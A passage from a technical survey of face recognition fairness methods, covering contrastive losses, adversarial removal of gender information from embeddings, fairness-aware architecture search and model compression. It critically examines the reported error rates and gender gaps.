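|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 2.07% | 1.62% | 2.41% | 1.73% | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.83% | 0.72% | 1.13% | 0.90% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| ArcFace | 1.08% | 1.01% | 1.37% | 1.21% | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The gap narrowed in all three networks because women's average error rate fell more than men's. The improvement also held for people who were not in the layer's training data, unlike the improvement from the larger margin on CelebA. But error rates rose for white people in two of the networks. With ResNet-50, the error rate fell from 1.26% to 0.60% for Asian women, but rose from 0.73% to 0.90% for white women and from 0.63% to 0.84% for white men. VGG-Face showed the same pattern, while with ArcFace all six groups improved.

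The improvement is smallest for ArcFace, the network most relevant to current systems. A change of 0.09 points is about 30 of the 36,000 genuine pairs for each gender. With the restricted version, ArcFace's gap stayed at about 0.28 points.

The researchers also did not compare their layer with one trained on ordinary triplets from the same data, so some of the gains may come from extra training on DiveFace rather than from the choice of triplets. The equal error rate is a lenient test because it uses a separate threshold for each group and allows about one false match in 100 comparisons. It can't show whether women would have fewer false matches at a single strict threshold for all groups.

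### Pushing the closest strangers apart

DeSCon, the loss that Linghu and colleagues proposed in August 2026, focuses on the rare high impostor scores that cause errors at strict thresholds. It keeps the ArcFace loss and adds a second term that compares images directly. For an image $a$ and another image $p$ of the same person, the added term is:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(s\cos(a,p))}{\sum_{x\in P\cup N}\exp(s\cos(a,x))}$$

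The set $P$ contains the other images of that person in the batch, and $N$ contains images of other people. The loss falls when images of the same person move closer together and when images of different people move apart. Because the scale $s$ is 64, the images in $N$ with the highest cosines have by far the most influence. An image with a cosine of 0.5 adds about 600 times as much to the sum as one with a cosine of 0.4.

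Linghu and colleagues tried several ways to choose the strangers. In their preferred version, DeSCon-Hard, $N$ contains only the ten images of other people in the same ethnic group that are most similar to $a$. They trained 50-layer and 100-layer networks from scratch on BUPT-Balancedface. In the table, each pair of values lists ArcFace first and DeSCon-Hard second. TMR is the true match rate, and FPD and FND are the Gini scores for false matches and false non-matches.

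| Test set | Layers | TMR | FPD | FND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW | 50 | 74.1% → 74.7% | 0.64 → 0.58 | 0.13 → 0.12 |
| RFW | 100 | 75.4% → 75.8% | 0.88 → 0.64 | 0.16 → 0.13 |
| BFW | 50 | 76.6% → 77.4% | 0.44 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.18 |
| BFW | 100 | 78.0% → 79.9% | 0.64 → 0.34 | 0.22 → 0.19 |
| VGGFace2 | 50 | 87.0% → 87.2% | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.13 → 0.12 |
| VGGFace2 | 100 | 87.9% → 88.0% | 0.87 → 0.80 | 0.144 → 0.138 |

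Every measure improved in every row with no loss of overall accuracy, though many of the changes are small. The FPD for the 50-layer network on RFW fell by as much as it would if one false match had moved from one ethnic group to another. The improvement for the 100-layer network on BFW is much larger.

When $N$ contained all the strangers in the same ethnic group instead of only the ten closest, the 50-layer network's FPD on RFW rose to 0.82, worse than with ArcFace alone. Adding a triplet loss to ArcFace instead of DeSCon's term also gave an FPD of 0.82 and lowered the TMR to 72.4%, although it reduced the FND to 0.10. This suggests that triplets may help more with false non-matches than with false matches, but on RFW these differences again depend on a few pairs.

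DeSCon-Hard also helped when the training data was unbalanced. After training on BUPT-Globalface, the 50-layer network had an FPD of 0.66 on BFW, compared with 0.82 for ArcFace, with almost the same TMR.

Linghu and colleagues trained DeSCon with ethnicity labels only and left other attributes for future work. In their results on BFW and VGGFace2, they group people by both ethnicity and gender, so differences between women and men affect the scores. But they do not report results for women and men separately, and a lower score could come entirely from smaller differences between ethnic groups. The method could still help women without gender labels, since a woman's closest lookalikes in her own ethnic group are probably mostly other women.

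The added comparisons increased training time by less than 1% and do not slow the finished network. The need for labels is a greater limitation. Linghu and colleagues used training sets of 1 to 2 million images because these have ethnicity labels, and they acknowledge that networks trained on much larger unlabelled collections are more accurate overall. Kotwal and Marcel's score penalty also needs group labels during training. Software could label the larger collections by gender, as Conti and colleagues' classifier did for 5 million images, but its mistakes would affect which strangers the network learns to tell apart.

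## Removing gender information from face embeddings

A network trained only to tell people apart also learns to encode their gender. Some researchers suspect that this information contributes to the gender gap and try to remove it from the embeddings. In *Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation*, Gong, Liu and Jain (2019) assume that an embedding that contains no information about gender, race or age would work equally well for every group.

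Researchers measure how much gender information remains by training a classifier to guess gender from some people's embeddings and testing it on other people's. The classifier's accuracy on the test is the gender readability. If the test has equal numbers of women and men, an accuracy of 50% is no better than chance.

### Privacy and accuracy

Removing gender information from embeddings is meant to protect privacy as well as reduce the gender gap in accuracy. Recognition systems usually store embeddings instead of photographs. Someone who steals the embeddings and has access to the same network can run gender-labelled photographs through it, train a classifier on the results, and predict the gender of everyone in the stolen database. Making gender hard to predict from the embeddings prevents this, whether or not it changes recognition errors. Reducing the accuracy gap this way depends on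 the hypothesis that the gap shrinks as gender becomes harder to predict.

A comparison of two networks gives some early evidence for that hypothesis. In *Towards Gender-Neutral Face Descriptors for Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition*, Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2020) measured gender readability of 76.0% for ArcFace and 80.5% for Crystalface. ArcFace also had the smaller gender gap in true match rate at three of four false match rates. The exception was the strictest rate, one in a million, where ArcFace's gap was twice as large as Crystalface's. Two networks are very little evidence, and Crystalface was less accurate overall, which could explain its larger gaps at the other three rates.

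Error rates can differ by gender even if embeddings contain no information about gender. The absence of that information only guarantees that nothing computed from a single embedding depends on gender, and a recognition error depends on two embeddings and on whether they show the same person. Suppose women's and men's embeddings are spread evenly over the same space, but two pictures of the same woman are typically 40 degrees apart and two pictures of the same man 20 degrees. Women then get more false non-matches, although a single embedding contains no information about gender.

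If gender information is completely removed, women's and men's embeddings are distributed identically, so two random women are as likely to land close together as two random men. Complete removal should therefore equalise false match rates at a global threshold, but not necessarily false non-match rates. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared many removal methods in *TEMPER* and found a similar pattern, in which the groups' false match rates moved closer together while false non-match rates rose.

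### How PASS works

Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *PASS*, remove gender by adversarial training, in which two networks with opposing goals train in turn. PASS stands for Protected Attribute Suppression System. It leaves the original backbone unchanged and adds a small network that turns each 512-number embedding into a new one with 256 numbers. Several gender classifiers, three in the ArcFace version, try to read gender from the new embeddings. Training has four stages:

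1. The small network and a classification head learn to identify the people in the training data.
2. The small network stays fixed while the gender classifiers learn to read gender from its output.
3. The gender classifiers stay fixed while the small network and the head train again, now to identify people and confuse the gender classifiers.
4. The small network stays fixed while one gender classifier trains on the new embeddings.

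The program then alternates between the third and fourth stages. Every 40 rounds, it resets the gender classifiers to random weights and retrains them, so that the small network cannot succeed just by exploiting the quirks of particular classifiers.

In the third stage, the loss is the usual identity loss plus a multiple of this penalty:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_m-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_w$$

Here $p_m$ and $p_w$ are the probabilities that a gender classifier assigns to "man" and "woman". The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when both are one half. It rises to 1.20 when the classifier assigns 90% to one gender and to 2.31 when it assigns 99%, whichever gender that is and whether or not it is correct. PASS uses only the classifier with the highest penalty, which is the one whose predictions from the small network's output are most confident.

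Training the gender classifiers one at a time removes gender information much more effectively than training them together. If they all trained together, the small network could move the gender information from one part of the embedding to another. The classifiers would adapt to the new location and lose the ability to detect gender in the old one, so the network could then move the information back. When only one classifier trains at a time, the others can still detect gender information in its earlier locations. When Dhar and colleagues trained all the classifiers together on ArcFace embeddings, gender could still be predicted with 81.8% accuracy, compared with 82.1% for the original embeddings. Training them one at a time reduced the accuracy to 73.7%.

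An operator can run PASS on stored embeddings without the original photographs and without retraining the backbone. A version called MultiPASS adds a second group of classifiers to remove information about race as well as gender.

### What PASS did to the gap

Dhar and colleagues tested PASS on IJB-C. The table shows their results for the ArcFace network, with gaps in percentage points. They report the gaps as absolute differences.

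| False match rate | Gap, original | Gap, PASS | Gap, MultiPASS | Overall TMR, original | Overall TMR, PASS | Overall TMR, MultiPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 92.9% | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 95.3% | 94.6% | 93.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 97.4% | 96.2% | 95.0% |

PASS narrowed the gap slightly at two of the three false match rates and widened it at the third. MultiPASS reduced gender readability further, to 68.4%, but narrowed the gap only at the strictest rate. On this network, lower readability did not reliably mean a smaller gap.

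Women did not benefit at the two more lenient rates either. With PASS, their TMR fell from 94.7% to 92.5% at an FMR of one in 10,000, and from 95.6% to 94.7% at one in 1,000. Dhar and colleagues do report an improvement for women at some rates stricter than one in 100,000.

Most of these changes are too small to interpret. IJB-C has about 2.1 million pairs of women, so at an FMR of one in 100,000, only about 20 false matches determine the threshold for women. The 2020 and 2021 papers also report different original gaps, 3 points and 1.5 points at an FMR of one in 10,000, for what appears to be the same ArcFace network on the same test. That difference is larger than PASS's effect at any of the three rates.

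The test also cannot show the benefit that theory predicts. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the original network's overall true match rate was 92.9%, higher than the rate for either men (92.1%) or women (90.0%). A single threshold would have put the overall rate between those two, so the researchers must have set separate thresholds. Separate thresholds give men and women the same false match rate, which hides the difference that removing gender should reduce.

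PASS had a larger effect on Crystalface, where gender readability fell from 86.7% to 80.5%. At an FMR of one in 1,000, the TMR gap disappeared because men's TMR fell from 95.2% to 90.9% and women's from 92.4% to 90.9%. This levelling down meant that the system rejected a larger share of genuine pairs for both genders, and nearly twice the previous share for men.

### The bias performance coefficient

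To weigh a smaller gap against lost accuracy, Dhar and colleagues introduced the bias performance coefficient (BPC):

$$\text{BPC}=\frac{G-G'}{G}-\frac{T-T'}{T}$$

Here $G$ and $T$ are the gap and the overall TMR before the change, and $G'$ and $T'$ are their values afterwards. The original network scores 0 by definition, and a method that closes the gap without lowering the TMR scores 1. For PASS on ArcFace at an FMR of one in 100,000, the gap shrank by 9.5% and the TMR fell by 1.1%, so the score is 0.084. At an FMR of one in 10,000, the score is −0.541 because the gap grew by about half.

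The formula gives a percentage change in a small gap the same weight as an equal percentage change in a large TMR. On Crystalface at one in 1,000, closing a gap of 2.8 points adds 1 to the score, while losing 4.1 points of overall TMR subtracts only about 0.04. PASS therefore scores 0.956 out of 1, although it made the system worse for both women and men. A system that accepted only 10% of genuine pairs, equally for both genders, would score about 0.1 and rank above the original network.

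In *Distill and De-bias*, Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021) point out another flaw. A method that widens the gap can still score well if it raises the true match rate enough. Reporting the true match rate separately for women and men avoids both problems.

### AGENDA and DebFace

PASS grew out of AGENDA, which the same research group proposed in the 2020 paper. AGENDA also adds a small network and trains it against gender classifiers, using batches with equal numbers of women and men. It reduced the readability of gender from 76.0% to 64.0% for ArcFace and from 80.5% to 67.3% for Crystalface. These figures are not comparable with those for PASS, because the researchers used a simpler classifier to measure readability for AGENDA.

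| Network | False match rate | Men's TMR | Women's TMR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 1 in 1,000,000 | 82% → 81% | 74% → 79% | 8 → 2 |
| ArcFace | 1 in 100,000 | 92% → 90% | 90% → 89% | 2 → 1 |
| ArcFace | 1 in 10,000 | 96% → 94% | 93% → 93% | 3 → 1 |
| Crystalface | 1 in 1,000,000 | 67% → 32% | 63% → 32% | 4 → 0 |
| Crystalface | 1 in 100,000 | 84% → 67% | 80% → 67% | 4 → 0 |
| Crystalface | 1 in 10,000 | 92% → 83% | 87% → 81% | 5 → 2 |

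In the first row, women's TMR rose by 5 points and men's barely fell. But only about two pairs of women determine the threshold at that false match rate, so the gain could easily be chance. In the other rows, women's TMR stayed the same or fell.

AGENDA reduced Crystalface's accuracy much more than ArcFace's. Dhar and colleagues found that the directions carrying the most identity information in Crystalface's embedding were also more strongly correlated with gender, so removing gender information removed more identity information too. When they trained an extra layer to separate people better, the gender gap returned as accuracy improved, with TMR at a false match rate of one in 100,000 rising from 67% to 75% for men and from 67% to 73% for women.

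DebFace (Gong et al., 2019) trains the whole backbone instead of an add-on. The backbone produces four separate lists of numbers, for identity, gender, age and race. Each list has its own classifier, and training pushes each classifier to assign equal probability to every class when it receives one of the other lists. A fifth classifier checks whether the four lists are statistically related, and the backbone learns to produce lists that make this classifier fail.

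A classifier could predict gender from Gong and colleagues' identity embedding with 73.4% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for an ordinary network's embedding. They measured the gender gap by AUC, which here measures how well the network separates genuine pairs from impostor pairs. The standard deviation of the two genders' AUCs fell from 0.50 to 0.15 percentage points. This is encouraging, but AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no real system would use, and the paper does not report true match rates by gender.

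The effect on overall accuracy was mixed. On IJB-C, the true match rate rose from 80.2% to 82.0% at a false match rate of one in 100,000 but fell from 92.9% to 89.5% at one in 1,000. Recombining the gender and race lists with the identity list raised these figures to 83.2% and 92.9%, so gender and race seem to help recognition.

DebFace also falsely matched people of different races or ages more often than the ordinary network did. The same should happen with gender, since a network that ignores gender has one less way to tell a woman from a man. A man might then unlock a woman's phone. The PASS and AGENDA gap measurements leave out such errors because they compare only people of the same gender.

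### Forcing every face towards one gender

An earlier method takes a different approach to confusing the classifier. Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019), in *SensitiveNets*, train extra layers so that a gender classifier gives the same answer, such as "man", for everybody. The penalty is:

$$\log\big(1+|0.9-P|\big)$$

$P$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the chosen gender. If the chosen gender is "woman", a man's embedding with $P=0.01$ has a penalty of 0.64, while a woman's with $P=0.99$ has a penalty of 0.09. Nearly all the penalty therefore falls on men's embeddings. The PASS penalty would be 2.31 for both.

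Morales and colleagues mainly aimed to protect privacy, and they expected this to improve fairness too. After they removed gender information, gender could be predicted from the embeddings with 58.8% accuracy, down from 97.7%. Recognition accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild fell from 98.4% to 95.8%, which they describe as a small drop, though the number of errors more than doubled. They tested fairness on predicting whether a face is smiling or attractive, using training data they had deliberately skewed by gender. They did not report recognition accuracy separately for women and men.

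Cherepanova and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CelebA. They added four layers to a trained ResNet-152. In one set of runs they forced the gender classifier towards "woman", which alters men's embeddings, and in another towards "man", which alters women's. The table shows rank-1 accuracy on new people.

| Embeddings altered | Penalty weight | Men's accuracy | Women's accuracy | Gender gap | Gender readability |
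|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 94.1% | 89.5% | 4.6 | 97.4% |
| Men's | 1 | 92.1% | 88.8% | 3.3 | 56.0% |
| Men's | 2 | 89.6% | 87.2% | 2.4 | 56.0% |
| Men's | 3 | 87.7% | 85.9% | 1.8 | 56.0% |
| Women's | 1 | 93.6% | 87.3% | 6.3 | 68.5% |
| Women's | 2 | 92.9% | 85.2% | 7.7 | 44.0% |
| Women's | 3 | 92.2% | 83.8% | 8.4 | 44.0% |

Altering men's embeddings cut the gap from 4.6 to 1.8 points, but only because men lost 6.4 points of accuracy and women lost 3.6. Altering women's embeddings raised the gap to 8.4 points, with women losing 5.7 and men 1.9. With ResNet-18, altering men's embeddings also cut the gap, from 4.6 to 2.7 points, and altering women's raised it to 7.6. Both genders lost accuracy each time. The method seems to reduce accuracy most for the gender whose embeddings it alters, so it narrows the gap only if that gender had the higher accuracy to begin with.

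This result does not directly apply to PASS, AGENDA or DebFace, which train embeddings so that a gender classifier assigns equal probability to both genders, and so affect both genders similarly. In the AGENDA and PASS tests, though, most reductions in the gap came with lower accuracy for both genders.

The readability figures of 56% and 44% in the table don't show that the altered embeddings are independent of gender, which is how Cherepanova and colleagues describe them. If 56% of the test images show women, a classifier would get these scores by answering "woman" every time or "man" every time. A classifier that scores 44% could do better by reversing every answer, so the network has made that classifier fail without necessarily removing the information. Öztürk and colleagues found that a newly trained classifier can still detect gender when the one used in training is reduced to chance,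 so they judge each method by the most successful of four kinds of newly trained classifier.

### Objections in principle

Cherepanova and colleagues also argue that gender-free embeddings are a bad goal in theory. Their first objection concerns unbalanced data, where a gender classifier with no useful information does best by always guessing the majority, which in CelebA is women. To fool this classifier, they argue, the network has to make men's embeddings resemble women's, which lowers accuracy for men.

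Their experiment does not test this, because the researchers chose which label to force, and the harm depended on that choice. Forcing the minority label, "man", hurt women most.

Balancing the batches also largely resolves the objection. If a batch has equal numbers of women and men, an uninformed classifier gives each a probability of one half, which minimizes the even-guess penalty. The problem arises with unbalanced batches. Men were 68% of the people in PASS's gender training data. An uninformed classifier that learned this ratio would have a penalty of 0.77 instead of the minimum of 0.69, so training would keep changing embeddings that no longer contained any gender information. But AGENDA used balanced batches and still lost accuracy, so imbalance cannot be the only cause of the loss.

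The second objection is mathematical. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier says "yes" equally often for women and men, although the true share of "yes" cases differs between them. Call these shares $p_w$ and $p_m$, and suppose the classifier has the same true positive rate $T$ and false positive rate $F$ for both genders. Then:

$$Tp_m+F(1-p_m)=Tp_w+F(1-p_w)$$

$$(T-F)(p_m-p_w)=0$$

Since the shares differ, $T$ must equal $F$. The classifier then outputs "yes" equally often whether the correct answer is yes or no, so it is useless. Any useful classifier built on gender-free information must therefore have different error rates for men and women. This is a serious problem in, for example, diagnosing a disease that is more common in men.

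It matters much less for verification, where "yes" means that two images show the same person. The share of genuine pairs depends on how people use the system, and there is no general reason for that share to differ between women and men. If it is the same for both, the second equation holds for any $T$ and $F$. The premise may also fail, because gender-free embeddings of single faces do not guarantee that decisions about pairs are independent of gender.

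Removing gender information also conflicts with identification, because a person's identity nearly always determines their recorded gender. Öztürk and colleagues show that an embedding from which identity can be recovered with certainty cannot be independent of gender. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a gallery has equal numbers of women and men, all equally likely to be the person in the probe. If the embedding reveals nothing about gender, that person is still equally likely to be a woman or a man, so no individual in the gallery can be the match with probability above one half. Rank-1 accuracy therefore cannot exceed 50%.

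The altered CelebA embeddings had a rank-1 accuracy of more than 80% for both genders. Anyone who knew the genders of the people in the gallery could therefore have matched most images to the right person and learned that person's gender, so the embeddings were far from gender-free in this strict sense.

Removal methods can achieve a weaker goal, which is to make a classifier trained on some people fail on others. This protects people whose gender the thief does not already know. The mathematics does not determine how much recognition accuracy must be lost, but so far the loss has been substantial. TEMPER, proposed by Öztürk and colleagues, reduced gender readability to at most 52.5% on ArcFace embeddings and kept a true match rate of 82.4% on IJB-C. The best earlier method kept 76.7% at the same level of readability. Such a loss may be acceptable for privacy, but it is a large one to accept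 for a smaller gender gap.

The PASS team soon tried an approach that does not remove gender. In *Distill and De-bias*, Dhar and colleagues argue that gender is integral to identity, so removing it generally lowers accuracy. They noticed that networks attend to different parts of women's and men's faces. To reduce this difference, they first train a network on men, then train a copy of it on women while penalising embeddings that differ from the first network's. They then train a third network on everybody while keeping it close to the second. They report a smaller gender gap on IJB-C than with earlier methods, including PASS, and higher accuracy than with adversarial removal.

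## Searching for network designs with a smaller gap

Almost all the methods so far keep the network's design and change the data, the loss or the embeddings. Engineers usually choose the most accurate design and then try to make it fairer. Dooley and colleagues argue that this is the wrong place to start. If part of the gender gap comes from the design itself, engineers could look for a fairer design from the beginning.

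A network's design, or architecture, is its layers and the connections between them. Dooley and colleagues also vary the hyperparameters, settings that engineers fix before training, such as the learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights). They first posted the work in 2022 and presented it in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

### Comparing existing designs

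The researchers first trained 29 architectures from a public software library on gender-balanced parts of CelebA and VGGFace2. These included ResNets and vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. They trained each architecture between 9 and 13 times, for a total of 355 runs. The runs used different learning rates, two or more optimisers (the rules that turn the loss into changes in the weights) and three losses: ArcFace, CosFace and the related MagFace.

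Across the networks, error (100% minus rank-1 accuracy) was only weakly correlated with the rank disparity between women and men. Differences in error accounted for about 1% of the variation in rank disparity on CelebA and 8% on VGGFace2. The number of weights in a network had no significant correlation with any of the fairness measures.

These correlations include networks with errors of up to 30%, which no engineer would choose. Among the most accurate networks, low error went with low disparity on VGGFace2 but not on CelebA, though only three CelebA networks had an error below 5%.

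Other experiments support the idea that a network's design affects the gap, though it need not be the only source. In Cherepanova and colleagues' 2022 tests, the gap after balanced training was nearly twice as large for ResNet-152 as for the small MobileFaceNet. Dooley and colleagues go further and call bias "inherent" to architectures, partly because untrained networks already do better on men. Differences between the photographs could also explain that result. The dataset also mattered in *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, which studied guessing gender rather than recognising people. The same model favoured women on some gender-balanced datasets and men on others.

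### Choosing between error and disparity

A network with low error may have high disparity, so often no single network is best on both measures. Dooley and colleagues therefore look for Pareto-optimal networks. A network is Pareto-optimal if no other network in the comparison is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

Of three networks trained on VGGFace2, DPN has an error of 3.56% and a rank disparity of 0.27, ReXNet has 4.09% and 0.27, and SMAC_301, which the search found, has 3.66% and 0.23. SMAC_301 beats ReXNet on both measures, so ReXNet is not Pareto-optimal. DPN has the lowest error and SMAC_301 the lowest disparity, so both are Pareto-optimal of the three, and the choice between them depends on how much extra error is acceptable for a smaller disparity.

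### How the search works

DPN (Dual Path Network) had the lowest error in the first study and was Pareto-optimal on both datasets, so Dooley and colleagues searched for variations on it. A DPN repeats a block of three convolutions many times. A convolution slides a small window over the image and computes weighted sums of the values inside it.

The search could replace each of the three operations with any of nine options, which combined three window widths (1, 3 or 5 points) with three placements of a step that rescales the numbers (before the convolution, after it or not at all). That makes 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible blocks, although Dooley and colleagues report 243. The search also chose the loss, the optimiser and the learning rate.

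Training every combination would take too long, so the researchers used a program called SMAC3. It uses the results so far to predict which settings are promising, trains a network with those settings, and updates its predictions. To save time, it trains each candidate for 25 passes through the data and continues to 100 only with the better ones.

The program also needs one number to compare candidates on two goals. The method they used, ParEGO, minimises:

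$$\max(w_e e,\;w_d d)+0.05\,(w_e e+w_d d)$$

Here $e$ and $d$ are the error and the disparity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $w_e$ and $w_d$ are weights that add up to 1. The lower score is better. Suppose candidate A has $e=0.2$ and $d=0.6$, and candidate B has 0.4 for both. With equal weights, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.22, so B is better. If error has a weight of 0.9, A scores 0.19 and B scores 0.38, so A is better. The program keeps changing the weights, which leads it to good networks with different balances between low error and low disparity.

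The search used only training and validation images. It produced three candidates for CelebA (SMAC_000, SMAC_010 and SMAC_680) and one for VGGFace2 (SMAC_301). Dooley and colleagues then retrained these networks and the best existing ones with three random seeds each, and evaluated them on test images.

The digits in each name stand for the three operations, but they conflict with the rest of the description. Dooley and colleagues write that the search preferred a window of 3 followed by rescaling, yet under their numbering none of the four networks contains that operation. SMAC_000 would have only windows of 1, so its blocks could not combine neighbouring parts of the picture. The published code is therefore a better guide for rebuilding the networks.

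On CelebA's validation images, the new networks beat every existing network of reasonable accuracy on both measures. On the test images, one version of DPN was also Pareto-optimal, but its error was 13%, compared with 3% to 4% for the new networks. Results for some existing designs, such as VoVNet and DenseNet, varied widely between random seeds, so some of the differences in the first study were probably due to chance.

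### Comparison with other fairness methods

Dooley and colleagues also applied three earlier methods to the new and existing networks: label flipping, which deliberately mislabels some training images; gender-specific margins; and SensitiveNets, which is meant to remove gender information. The table shows the error and rank disparity on VGGFace2. Swin is a vision transformer.

| Method | SMAC_301 | DPN | ReXNet | Swin |
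|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66%, 0.23 | 3.56%, 0.27 | 4.09%, 0.27 | 5.47%, 0.38 |
| Label flipping | 4.95%, 0.18 | 5.87%, 0.32 | 5.73%, 0.45 | 5.75%, 0.44 |
| Gender-specific margins | 4.14%, 0.25 | 6.06%, 0.36 | 5.47%, 0.26 | 5.23%, 0.25 |
| SensitiveNets | 6.20%, 0.41 | 4.76%, 0.34 | 4.75%, 0.25 | 5.03%, 0.30 |

The three earlier methods raised the error in 10 of the 12 cases and the disparity in seven. All three made both measures worse on DPN. Only Swin, which started with the highest error and disparity, clearly benefited, from gender-specific margins and from SensitiveNets.

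The table supports a narrower claim than the one Dooley and colleagues make in a summary of the work, where they write that architecture and hyperparameters are "much more important and impactful" than the choice of fairness method. Without any method, disparity ranges from 0.23 to 0.38 across the four networks. Adding a method changes it by as much as 0.18, so the methods have effects at least as large as the choice among these networks, but they are less likely to help.

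Rank disparity does not show what happened to women and men separately, but Dooley and colleagues also report a ratio of the two genders' error rates. If the test had equal numbers of images of women and men, that ratio and the overall error give approximate error rates for each gender:

| Network and method | Women's error | Men's error | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC_301 | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.0 points |
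| SMAC_301, label flipping | 5.8% | 4.1% | 1.7 points |
| SMAC_301, gender-specific margins | 5.9% | 2.4% | 3.5 points |
| SMAC_301, SensitiveNets | 8.3% | 4.0% | 4.3 points |
| DPN | 5.9% | 2.1% | 3.8 points |
| ReXNet | 5.8% | 2.3% | 3.5 points |
| Swin | 7.8% | 3.1% | 4.7 points |

By these estimates, the search reduced women's error by 0.7 points compared with DPN and left men's almost unchanged. This is better than narrowing the gap by making results worse for men, but the improvement is small, and women's error is still about 2.4 times men's. Label flipping on SMAC_301 narrowed the gap further but nearly doubled men's error.

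Even the small improvement is uncertain, because Dooley and colleagues list DPN's error as 3.56% beside its rank disparity but as 3.98% beside the other four fairness measures. The estimates above use 3.98%. With 3.56%, DPN's estimated error for women would be 5.3%, practically the same as SMAC_301's. Their claim that SMAC_301 beats the other networks on both error and fairness also holds only if 3.98% is correct.

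On CelebA, SMAC_000 with label flipping reached a rank disparity of only 0.03, which means that the average ranks for women and men were almost equal. But label flipping also raised its error from 3.25% to 5.20%, a 60% increase. Label flipping made the other two new CelebA networks far worse, so the SMAC_000 result looks more like a lucky combination than a reliable method.

The comparison with ArcFace on CelebA has a larger inconsistency. In the text, Dooley and colleagues report errors of 4.35% for ArcFace and 3.10% for their best network, an improvement of about 1.3 points. In the comparison table, the errors are 11.30% and 3.22%, an improvement of about 8 points. They do not explain the difference. ArcFace is a loss that can train any backbone, so its two figures may come from different backbones or settings. The 4.35% figure is the fairer baseline, because a new design should be compared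 with the best version of the existing method.

### Gender information in the new networks

To find out why the new networks are fairer, Dooley and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict gender from the last two layers. The classifiers were much less accurate on the new networks than on existing ones. Dooley and colleagues conclude that the new designs do not use gender to identify people.

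This is a stronger conclusion than the test allows. The classifiers were linear, so they could only detect gender information that a flat boundary can separate. A more flexible classifier might still detect gender. PASS also made gender harder to detect from ArcFace embeddings without reliably narrowing the gap. The result is still interesting because methods that remove gender information usually make recognition less accurate, while these networks had a low error even though gender was harder to detect.

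### Accuracy on other datasets

Dooley and colleagues also tested the networks, without further training, on public sets of image pairs. Random guessing would be right half the time on each set.

| Trained on | Network | Labeled Faces in the Wild | Front and side views (CFP-FP) | Large age differences (AgeDB) | Varied poses (CPLFW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | DPN | 93.0% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 73.0% |
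| VGGFace2 | SMAC_301 | 96.6% | 86.6% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| CelebA | DPN | 91.1% | 70.6% | 68.2% | 60.8% |
| CelebA | SMAC_000 | 95.0% | 74.2% | 80.2% | 64.2% |

The new networks were clearly better than DPN on every set, so the search found designs that work for more than one group of test images. They also had smaller differences in accuracy between age groups. On AgeDB, the largest difference was 18.8 points for SMAC_301 and 22.5 for DPN. On RFW, which has four ethnic groups, the new networks were Pareto-optimal on all five fairness measures. Searching for a smaller gender gap therefore does not seem to have worsened inequality by age or race.

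All these networks are weak by current standards, however. SMAC_301 makes about seven times as many errors on Labeled Faces in the Wild as ArcFace, which reached 99.53% in 2018. On CPLFW, a compressed 50-layer network in *Ef-QuantFace* (2024) reached 93.65%. In the 2022 version of their work, Dooley and colleagues also trained networks on CelebA and tested them on images from VGGFace2. Only the new networks had an error below 50%.

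Small training sets probably explain much of this. VGGFace2 has about 3.1 million images and CelebA far fewer, and Dooley and colleagues used only part of each. According to *WebFace260M*, which introduces a large public dataset, Google trained a network on 200 million images and Facebook one on 500 million. A design that helps with little data may make no difference with a hundred times as much. The better results on every set also suggest that part of the fairness gain is a by-product of better embeddings. Searching the same designs for accuracy alone would show how much the fairness goal adds.

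Dooley and colleagues do not say whether the people in their test images were also in the training data. This matters because when Cherepanova and colleagues trained with a larger margin for women, the gap narrowed for people in the training data but widened for others. Nearest-neighbour error and rank disparity use no threshold, so they cannot show whether the new networks make fewer false matches between women.

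The work took 88,493 hours on graphics processors, or about ten years on a single one, and produced an estimated 8.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Conti and colleagues trained their fairness add-on in eight hours on one processor. Other engineers could reuse a finished design without repeating the search, but they would benefit only if its advantage carries over to their data.

Later researchers have applied similar ideas to other tasks. *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024) describes a search that chooses both the network design and the method of assembling training batches. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), on detecting fake faces held up to a camera, cites Dooley and colleagues as evidence that design matters. It also warns that vision transformers are not automatically fairer, which is consistent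 with Swin's results on VGGFace2.

### Making networks smaller

Phones and cameras often need a smaller network than the one engineers trained. Engineers can compress the network by quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits, or by pruning, which deletes connections that seem unimportant. Either step might affect accuracy for one gender more than the other. Caldeira, Neto and colleagues (2024) warn in *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* that many studies check only overall accuracy, which can hide a larger loss for one group.

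The evidence on face recognition concerns ethnicity. *Compressed Models Decompress Race Biases* (Neto, Caldeira and colleagues, 2023) reduced the numerical precision of four networks from 32 bits to 6 and tested them on RFW. The error ratio in the table is the worst group's error rate divided by the best group's.

| Network | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across groups | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
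| MobileFaceNet | 91.8% → 85.7% | 2.41 → 3.36 | 2.1 → 1.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 95.2% → 94.3% | 1.66 → 1.95 | 2.5 → 2.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.3% → 96.3% | 0.57 → 1.56 | 2.4 → 3.2 |
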